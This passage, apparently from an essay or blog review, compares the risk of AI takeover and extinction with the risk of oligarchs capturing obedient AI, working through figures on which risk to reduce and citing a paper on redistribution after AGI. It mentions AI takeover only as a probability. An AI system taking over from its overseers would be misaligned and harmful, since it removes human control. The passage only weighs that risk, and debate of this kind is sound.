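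The probability of capture by oligarchs also affects what people worried about AI should work on. If Alexander's 20 percent chance of an AI takeover means a 20 percent chance of extinction, then 20 of every 100 futures with AGI end that way. If oligarchs capture 5 percent of the other 80, halving the risk of extinction adds 9.5 good futures, while halving the risk of capture adds two. If they capture 40 percent, halving the risk of extinction adds six, because oligarchs capture four of the ten futures saved, while halving the risk of capture adds 16. One angry commenter went further and called alignment work treason, arguing that it turns a race to build something lethal into a race to rule the world.

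These calculations treat capture as a failure as bad as extinction, which Alexander wouldn't accept. In his post, capture sounds both unlikely and comfortable. Yet he later gave a 30 percent chance that humanity, if it survives, loses its potential anyway, and that figure includes regimes with abhorrent values. Such a regime isn't the same as oligarch capture, but if the two overlap much, the figure is hard to reconcile with capture being so unlikely.

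Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classify the main proposals for universal redistribution and warn that people with little savings could lose their livelihoods during the transition. But these proposals need a government willing and able to carry them out, so Alexander's question about whom the AIs obey comes first. If Bear is right about redundant capitalists, most of the rich have as much to fear as anyone from an AI that obeys only the company that built it.
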